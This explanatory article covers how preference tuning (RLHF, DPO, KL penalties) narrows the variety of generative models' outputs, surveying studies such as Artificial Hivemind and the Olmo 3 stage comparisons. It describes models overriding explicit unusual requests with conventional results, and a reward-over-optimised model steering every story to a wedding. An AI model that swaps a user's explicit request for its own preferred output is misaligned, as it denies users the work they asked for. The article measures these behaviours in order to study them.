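# Preference Tuning and Unusual Requests: Why Generative Models Drift Toward Typical Outputs

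## How preference tuning works, and the two claims about it

Preference tuning is the further training of a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on human judgements about which of several outputs is better. It is one of the steps that turn a raw predictor of text or images into a product. OpenAI credited the method when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and other developers soon adopted it. Critics say that preference tuning makes a model's outputs more alike, and that it makes a model respond to unusual requests with conventional results, so that someone who asks for an ugly picture gets a pretty one. People often treat these as one complaint, but they describe different failures and require different evidence.

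### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which they train to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and soon an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two sentences with the name and the dates of both terms. Changing topic like this is useless in a product, but it is also the source of a base model's variety, since the same few words could open a news story, a quiz or a scraped web page, and each run can follow a different one.

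Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token method as before. It mostly learns the format of an exchange, in which an answer follows a question and then ends. The recipe for InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, became the template for the field. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers.

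People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the next stage collects comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers make 36), and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which is respectable for this kind of work but leaves more than a quarter with no shared preference for a model to learn.

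Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Disagreement among labelers only makes the gap smaller, and the reward model keeps no record of which labelers preferred which answer.

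Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. No human judges anything at this point; the InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts without labels. Left to run freely, the process would push towards whatever scores highest, so developers subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The quantity to maximise is

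E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For one answer the charge is β times the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become. If tuning makes an answer ten times as likely as it was, the charge is about 2.3β, and the change pays only if the gain in reward is larger than that. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the score.

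*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty serves two purposes. It keeps the model's answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. It also discourages the model from "collapsing to a single mode", that is, giving one answer over and over. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes a stronger claim, that without the penalty the best possible policy places all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

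In the InstructGPT recipe, the reference π_ref is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty protects whatever variety that model still has. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the range of answers, the penalty holds the model to that narrower range and does not restore the base model's variety.

Running this pipeline is laborious, so many developers now use a shortcut. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same objective, including the penalty, can be rewritten so that the language model trains directly on the pairs. For each pair, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement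 learning, but it keeps β and still relies on pooled choices. The reward is also still present, implicitly, in the trained model, and Rafailov and colleagues call the language model "secretly a reward model" in their subtitle.

The full sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People often use "RLHF" loosely for all of post-training, meaning all training after the base model, and this has become more misleading over time. To train the Think version of the open model Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relies heavily on answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They also made a variant that skips the first two steps and applies reinforcement learning on checkable answers directly to the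 base model. Lambert describes more elaborate procedures from 2026, in which developers train separate specialist models (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) and then distil their skills into one final model. When a chatbot keeps repeating itself, that behaviour is the combined result of all these steps.

Image generators can go through a similar process. The base model learns to reproduce captioned pictures from a large collection that includes holiday snaps and bad scans. Developers then train a second model, called an aesthetic reward model, on people's ratings of pictures or their choices between two, and use its scores to steer the generator. They can do this by reinforcement learning, by a version of DPO, or by using the scores to pick which pictures the generator trains on next. If the reward model's only input is the picture, a murky photograph gets a low score whether or not the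 user asked for one. A reward model that also takes the prompt as input could give a murky photograph a higher score when the user asked for one, provided the people who supplied the judgements did so too.

### Sampling temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Temperature is a setting that controls this draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Below 1, it exaggerates the differences between them, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Above 1, it makes them more even. Formally, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

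Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At temperature 2 these become about 70%, 22% and 7%, and at temperature 0.5 they become about 99%, 1% and nearly 0%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the third token's probability changes in the same way whether it is a fresh idea or a typing error.

A comparison of how varied two models' outputs are has to hold the temperature fixed, because otherwise any difference may only reflect the setting. Raising the temperature is also an obvious way to try to make a model less repetitive. Whether it works depends on whether the model's less probable answers are good alternatives or mostly nonsense. Some users can no longer adjust the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring the setting.

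### Two different failures

The prompt "a joke about coffee" has thousands of acceptable answers. A model that tells the same joke a hundred times in a row has lost output diversity. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly all the probability is on one or a few answers. A single answer cannot reveal either problem, because the joke may be excellent and satisfy someone who asks only once.

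A different kind of prompt, such as "a blurred, badly lit photograph", is specific and permitted but describes something most people would not want. If the model returns a crisp picture in golden evening light, this is an override, in which the model produces a conventional version instead of the one requested. One such output is enough to disappoint the user, but it takes several attempts to tell an override from bad luck. It also takes some evidence that the model can make a blurred picture at all, since an inability to do so would look the same to the user. A refusal is different because the user at least knows that the request has failed.

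A model can have either failure without the other. One imagined model always tells the same coffee joke, word for word, but follows unusual instructions. When asked for a coffee joke with no punchline, narrated by the kettle, it writes one, and when asked for a blurred photograph, it produces one. A second imagined model has a hundred coffee jokes and never repeats itself, but it answers the request for a blurred photograph with a hundred different scenes, all sharp and attractively lit. A test that counts distinct answers would fail the first model and pass the second, even though the first would be far better for someone with odd tastes and clear instructions.

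Evidence that a model's outputs are similar therefore doesn't show that it overrides users' requests, and a model may still override them even if its outputs vary. The two problems could share a cause. If tuning lowers the probability of everything unpopular, it might do so both when the prompt leaves the choice open and when it explicitly asks for something unpopular. But a specific request also changes what raters are supposed to reward, and InstructGPT was explicitly intended to follow instructions. Its labelers found that it kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. However, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers were not the people who wrote the prompts and could misjudge what those people wanted. If a prompt asks for a "badly lit" picture, a labeler comparing a gloomy image with a lovely one has to decide whether the writer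 meant it.

Writing on the subject often uses one name for both failures. For example, the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* lists an inability to produce random numbers and a refusal to write unrhymed poetry as symptoms. The random-number problem is a lack of diversity, because any single number is a good reply and the fault appears only over many draws. Rhyming when the user has asked for no rhyme is an override of the request.

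### The 2022 post and its correction

The remarks about the KL penalty from 2020 and early 2022 show that researchers who trained models with reinforcement learning already knew it could narrow the range of their outputs. The concern reached a wider audience in November 2022, when janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared two OpenAI models available at the time, the base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-002.

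When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same reply each time, that the question has no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of this reply, the text usually adjusted for a while and then drifted back to nearly the same ending. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model clearly favoured 97. The bias remained when the prompt said the number came from a fair die, but presenting the prompt as a Python interpreter session made the distribution much flatter.

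janus also tried the temperature cure. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, and up to the point of breakdown it was still heading for the same answer about there being no universal answer. For this model, at least on this prompt, the gap between the favourite and everything else was so steep that heat let in nonsense before it let in alternatives.

The original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not trained the post's main example, text-davinci-002, with RLHF. Within weeks, janus learned this from several sources and added a correction at the top of the post. By janus's account, nobody had objected to the assumption that RLHF was used in months of conversations with dozens of people. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7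 out of 7. The comparison was also weak because davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002, as janus concedes in a footnote.

The observations still hold after the correction, but they no longer have an explanation. Human preference may still be a cause, because the labelers' ratings decided which outputs went into the training set. Their judgements of quality therefore shaped the model even without a reward model or any reinforcement learning. Some of those outputs may also have come from models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits. Or imitating a small, polished set of answers may be enough to narrow a model. The evidence in the post cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The post also includes an anecdote that implicates reinforcement learning more directly. According to the researcher Paul Christiano,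 a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-trained against a reward for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. But this is only an anecdote, and the reward measured cheerfulness, which is very different from people's overall preference between two answers.

The first explanation persisted. In March 2023, the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* complained that the connection between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck" despite the correction. In a footnote to *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, another post from that year, one author admitted that they had initially blamed RLHF but now considered it less responsible.

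This is why the stages of tuning have to be examined separately. Comparing a base model with a finished product can show that something in post-training reduced variety, but not which step did it, and preference tuning is only one of the candidates. To identify the step, a researcher needs the same model saved after each stage and sampled with the same prompts at the same temperature. OpenAI's customers in 2022 did not have these saved versions. Open projects such as Olmo 3 now publish them, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity at each step in a series of models trained under controlled conditions.

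## How similar the answers of deployed models are

The 2022 observations about text-davinci-002 covered one model and a handful of prompts. Researchers have since sampled dozens of deployed models, often on prompts that real users wrote. They mostly find that answers to the same prompt closely resemble each other, even when the models come from rival companies. It is harder to say how much of this is repetition, because that depends on how researchers measure similarity and what they compare it with.

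### Measuring similarity of meaning

Two answers can share an idea without sharing many words, so most studies use embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If you picture each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the cosine similarity of two passages is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

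cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embedding vectors of two answers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs of answers to a prompt measures how alike the answers are. Scores depend on the embedding model, the length of the answers and how much the prompt constrains them, so a 0.8 in one study may not mean the same as a 0.8 in another.

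Another approach is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count exaggerates variety when most of the ideas are rare, so researchers often report an effective number, which takes account of how common each one is:

N = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. If five ideas are equally common, N is 5. If 80 of 100 metaphors about time compare it to a river, 10 to a thief and 10 to a weaver, the sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and N is about 1.9. An even split between rivers and thieves would give an N of 2.0, though the set of answers is very different, so it helps to know the share of the most common answer as well.

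### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They started with 37,426 short English queries and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 with many acceptable answers. About 58% of these ask for creative content, and 15% for help with brainstorming.

They then chose 100 representative queries and collected 50 answers to each query from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Their sampling settings also excluded the least probable tokens at each step, which slightly reduces variety by itself. But they got much the same result at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text readable by dropping tokens far less probable than the most probable one. The most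 extreme repetition became rarer, though 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

Switching to another model didn't change the answers much. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

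The best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a flat map, where they formed two visible groups. In the larger group, time was a river, and in the smaller one it was a weaver.

### Different ideas with similar scores

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. The only one Jiang and colleagues gave was pairs of answers to unrelated queries, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One pair consisted of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers by any writer who stays on topic would score higher than this. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a vocabulary and a format, even when their ideas differ.

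They instead compared answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They obtained the original answers of 43 of the Hivemind models. When they used clusters of embeddings to separate the ideas, on 50 prompts, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labeled the ideas from the text alone, on 15 prompts, the median was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. Cosine similarity was generally a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

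This comparison reduces the Hivemind result but does not eliminate it. In the original result, 61.2% of ordinary pairs of answers pass the threshold. That is 1.9 times the rate for pairs with different ideas when clustering identifies them (32%), and 3.1 times the rate when labels do (20%). The new comparison may also be too strict, because it uses only text by models. If models write in a similar style, their different ideas will look more alike than different people's ideas would. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that only human answers could settle this. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues keep the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale but add that they are "not a matched baseline".

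Further analysis did not support the two groups of time metaphors. A two-dimensional plot of the 43-model data keeps less than a fifth of the variation in the embeddings, so it can easily make scattered answers look neatly grouped. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label what each answer compared time to, counting an answer once for each comparison it made. In 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. In the original data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

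The river was the dominant metaphor, and the long tail of others is weak evidence of variety. Much of that tail came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and the effective number of metaphors fell from 6.23 to 1.86. The tail does show that the models can produce alternatives, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording the prompt raises measured variety.

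The example of time also produces more repetition than some other topics. Across twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance, the most common idea accounted for about 70% of answers about change and about time, but only 23% of answers about nature. On the original measure of repetition within a model, the newer models they tested still averaged 0.805 across these topics. The two groups of researchers therefore agree on the measurement but disagree about how much of it reflects repeated ideas.

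### Comparisons with people

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might be as repetitive as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small pilot with paid online respondents, but they dropped the data because they suspected language models had written most of it.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three psychological tests of creativity to 102 people and 22 models. One test asks for creative uses of a common object such as a fork, another for a chain of up to 20 associated words, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the statistics they used seven models, each from a different company, so that similarities between related models wouldn't distort the result. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, slightly ahead on two tests and slightly behind on the third,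 but as a group their answers varied far less than the people's on all three.

Wenger and Kenett also checked whether models seem alike only because they phrase things alike. When they kept only one-word answers in one analysis of the object test, the gap between models and people roughly halved but remained clear. Because some of the paid respondents might have used chatbots, they also looked at data from in-person tests run before such tools became common, and found broadly similar variety. Five Llama models were barely more alike, on average, than the seven unrelated models, so switching to a different company's model added little variety. The journal version appeared as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

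Listing uses for a fork differs from what people usually ask chatbots to do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, with people and models answering the same open-ended prompts in 13 languages. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers were more alike than people's, even though a typical model answer covered four themes and a typical person's covered one. The models' answers were also longer (31 words, against 12 for people), which may explain part of the difference.

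| Study | Task | Similarity, models | Similarity, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett | Uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Chain of associations | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 |
| *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* | Open-ended prompts, 13 languages | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Survey question | 0.535 | 0.347 |

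The figures are average cosine similarities, and they can be meaningfully compared only within each row. In the multilingual row, people answering the same prompt scored 0.657, far above what unrelated texts usually score, so the shared prompt accounts for much of the raw similarity. The models still scored well above the people, so the row gives some support to both sides of the Hivemind dispute.

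That row also compares a single model answering repeatedly with a group of different people. One person writing fifty metaphors about time might also repeat themselves. The group is the right comparison if many people take their ideas from the same chatbot, but it matters much less to someone who wants one good metaphor. When *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compared different models with each other, the gap was smaller. Answers from two different models were still more alike than answers from two people in 12 of the 13 languages, by 0.093 on average.

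In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether models sound alike because they all answer as the same default assistant. Using metaphors by native and non-native English writers, they asked three models to write as each of these people, supplying details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than the human ones. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Raising the temperature increased diversity only up to a limit, which GPT-4o mini exceeded at temperature 2, but about one word in seven was then gibberish.

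*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity without embeddings, by asking 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, up to eight times each, and counting the matches. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. Of the 122 different words the models gave, "serendipity" was among the rarest in ordinary English, so word frequency can't explain that choice.

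Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates who were surveyed around 2004 and asked to list members of a category. Only 31% of the students named an oak first when listing trees. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Parikh also counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists, while the models gave single words. The students were also a narrow group. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, which the models almost never did. A broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers.

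The problem persists in newer models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, always pairing models from different companies. Average similarity on the object-uses test rose from about 0.50 to above 0.60. On the Hivemind queries it rose only slightly, from about 0.66 to just under 0.68, and the study took only one answer per model to each prompt. Parikh found that answers became more conventional over successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases, while those of several recent Claude models became less so. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear overall trend.

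### Reward models and disagreement among raters

Similar answers are a greater loss when people prefer different ones, and Jiang and colleagues found that people often do. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. For 50 of the queries, people rated 15 answers per query from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. On some pairs, their choices were spread almost evenly across the options. Datasets for preference tuning often have only about three raters per item, which is too few to tell a split opinion from noise.

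The team then scored the same answers with six reward models, four judges (language models prompted to grade text), and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to each answer. All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less well when people rated the answers about equally or when the raters disagreed with each other.

This matters for preference tuning because, if people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one even though people don't. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models do score equally liked answers differently. But the fall in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any imperfect scorer will match people's ratings less well once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed and the remaining answers differ less in quality. They also didn't train a model on these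 scores, so they identify a way preference tuning could narrow a model's answers but don't show that it has.

### Why samples from finished models cannot identify the cause

The settings a provider chooses, as well as training, can make a deployed model's answers more alike. Parikh found that whether a model writes out reasoning before it answers matters a good deal. Of 25 models that let the user turn this reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

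Models from different companies may also give similar answers because their developers draw on the same data or train on text generated by other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not identify the cause.

DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base model, which narrows the possible causes of differences between them a little. Parikh found that V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Later training can evidently change the variety of a model's answers a great deal, and in this case it increased variety. But DeepSeek both continued the model's training and changed its reinforcement learning between the two releases, so it's unclear from this comparison which change was responsible.

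Preference tuning may not be the cause of this similarity. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used open models with saved intermediate versions and found that answers to the Hivemind queries were strongly alike after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. They suspect that the tendency starts in the base model. Sampling only the finished model can't show which stage produced the repetition.

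## Models compared before and after tuning

Since 2022, researchers have compared copies of a model saved after successive stages of training, a comparison missing from the early observations. This measures a stage's effect on a model that has already been through the earlier stages, so it can't show what preference tuning would do if applied directly to a base model.

In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. They found no meaningful difference when the task was to follow general instructions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on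 the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished answers. Whether a training stage appears to reduce variety can therefore depend on which of these a researcher measures.

### Olmo 3 at every stage

The open model Olmo 3 made a much fuller comparison possible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarising news, solving maths problems, writing stories and discussing contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

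The 13 versions share one base model. The developers used supervised fine-tuning to train the Think line on about 2.3 million worked answers by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line went through the same three stages as Think, but with a broader mix of examples, including some from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero versions had only the reinforcement learning.

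The main measure was the average embedding distance (one minus cosine similarity) between two answers to the same prompt. It fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance. Some rows are off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Line and task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
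|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Think, contested topics | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |

On average, DPO reduced diversity slightly in the Think line and substantially in the Instruct line. Its effect on the Instruct line varied widely by task. DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on a test of predicting a program's output and 53% on one set of news summaries, but only 9% on stories and 11% on contested topics. For the prompts where people are most likely to want variety, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity in both lines.

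The developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and the second round of supervised fine-tuning raised this to the Instruct figure of 62%. The broader examples therefore increased diversity, at least in a model that two teachers had already narrowed. DPO then removed more than a third of the Instruct model's diversity, compared with about a tenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers in each pair are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference between them to learn from.

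Reinforcement learning on the base model kept 93% of the diversity without a KL penalty. This is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument that the best policy without the penalty puts all its probability on one answer, because their argument concerns the end point of training, which a real run may never get near. The RL-Zero models hadn't changed much in other ways either, and variety is easier to preserve when training teaches the model little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

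When asked for stories, the tuned model, Think, told much the same story in different words. A measure of how many different short phrases appear across the 16 answers rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in varied wording may come from the base model repeating phrases within a single story. The measure pools all 16 answers, so repetition within a story lowers the score as well as repetition between stories.

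The Think models reason before they answer, which could be another cause. Parikh found that most models gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately by giving them an empty block of reasoning, and concluded that this did not restore variety. Their figures support this for most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. These summaries were also much worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so errors probably account for much of the recovered variety.

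### Losing errors and losing good answers

There are many ways to get something wrong, so a model that stops making mistakes will seem less varied. To isolate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured how much all 16 answers to a prompt differed from one another, then how much the correct ones did. If the correct answers are less varied than they were before tuning, the model has lost good alternatives, not just errors.

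The share of the loss that came from narrowing among correct answers varied widely by task. It was 83% on prompts with explicit constraints, 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The published distances for individual models imply higher shares for some tasks. On the school maths problems, the final Think model is 0.121 below the base model across all answers and 0.085 below it among correct answers, a share of 70%. The same calculation gives 65% for the programming set reported at 38%. The ranking of the tasks stays the same, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

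The results on prompts with explicit constraints bear on the claim that tuned models override requests. The base model met all the constraints in 45% of its answers and the final Instruct model in 82%, even though training eliminated more good alternatives on this task than on any other. However, these were constraints that a program can verify, and such constraints rarely ask for anything people would dislike.

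Stories have no correct answer for a program to check, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare the tuned models' stories with the base model's. Both final models won more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This measure, the Vendi score, works like the effective number of ideas but uses the similarities between answers instead of sorting them into groups. The Instruct model already won 93% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning raised its win rate by about four percentage points and removed a further 13% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity and won about half the time.

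A win rate of 97% doesn't show that the gain in quality was worth the loss of variety. The judge compared two stories at a time, and so could not mark a model down for writing the same story repeatedly. A base model is also easy to beat, because it has had no training in treating a prompt as a request. Karouzos and colleagues treat these judgements as background, not as their main evidence.

The result was less one-sided when people judged poems. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, held a small contest in which the base models wrote the most original poems in every case. Tuning appeared to make the poems more pleasant but less original. Preference tuning usually learns from a single overall verdict of "better", which would not separate these two qualities.

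### Randomness

West and Potts mainly studied tasks in which a predictable answer is a bad one. Every tuned version they tested came from the same Llama 3.1 base, whereas janus's 2022 post had no matching base model for comparison. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but spread its answers far more evenly. In a list of ten random numbers, the base model repeated numbers about as often as a truly random process would. The tuned models mostly avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random.

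They also had the models play rock paper scissors, and hide and seek with seven hiding places, against a program that read each model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter versions tuned with the Tulu 3 recipe.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
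| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

DPO caused about two thirds of the fall from the base model's score in rock paper scissors and a little under half of the fall in hide and seek. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers added almost nothing to either.

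Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested how the wording of a request affects the outputs of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 at four stages of training. They posed 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, with 100 different lead-ins, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal phrasings. The numbers the base models produced most often depended heavily on the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every lead-in produced the same distribution, which closely matched one that the base model had produced for one of the lead-ins. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the most likely numbers even more likely, raising their share to about 1.4 times the original in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tulu 3.

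On this account, supervised fine-tuning selects which answers a model favours, and the later stages strengthen that preference. The pattern was weaker for numbers between 1 and 500, where there are too many possible answers to identify the favourites. For one-word metaphors about time, the team couldn't identify the original distribution in the base model, but the later stages still concentrated probability on the answers that supervised fine-tuning had made common.

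### Other models and measures

Some comparisons cover only the start and end of tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B each question ten times, using TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of words. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned version. By the paper's measure, tuning cut the variety of answers by a factor of 2.6. The share of questions with a single group depends on the grouping method. In a larger run on a tuned model, it was 40% using word pairs and 79% using embeddings. Because the questions are factual, repeating an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong or there are several good ones.

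Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, based on a test of Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. The share of questions with a single group of answers rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But 4.0% is far below Qwen's 28.5%, and Tulu 3 reached only 0.5% after both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Zephyr test can't show which stage caused the collapse in Qwen.

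Another approach measures the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens open to a model at each step, averaged over an answer. Small differences compound, so a branching factor of 2 allows about a million different continuations of 20 tokens, while a factor of 1.2 allows about 38. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on reasoning, news and story writing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, reports that tuning concentrates probability sharply at the start of an answer, where a base model still has many possible continuations.

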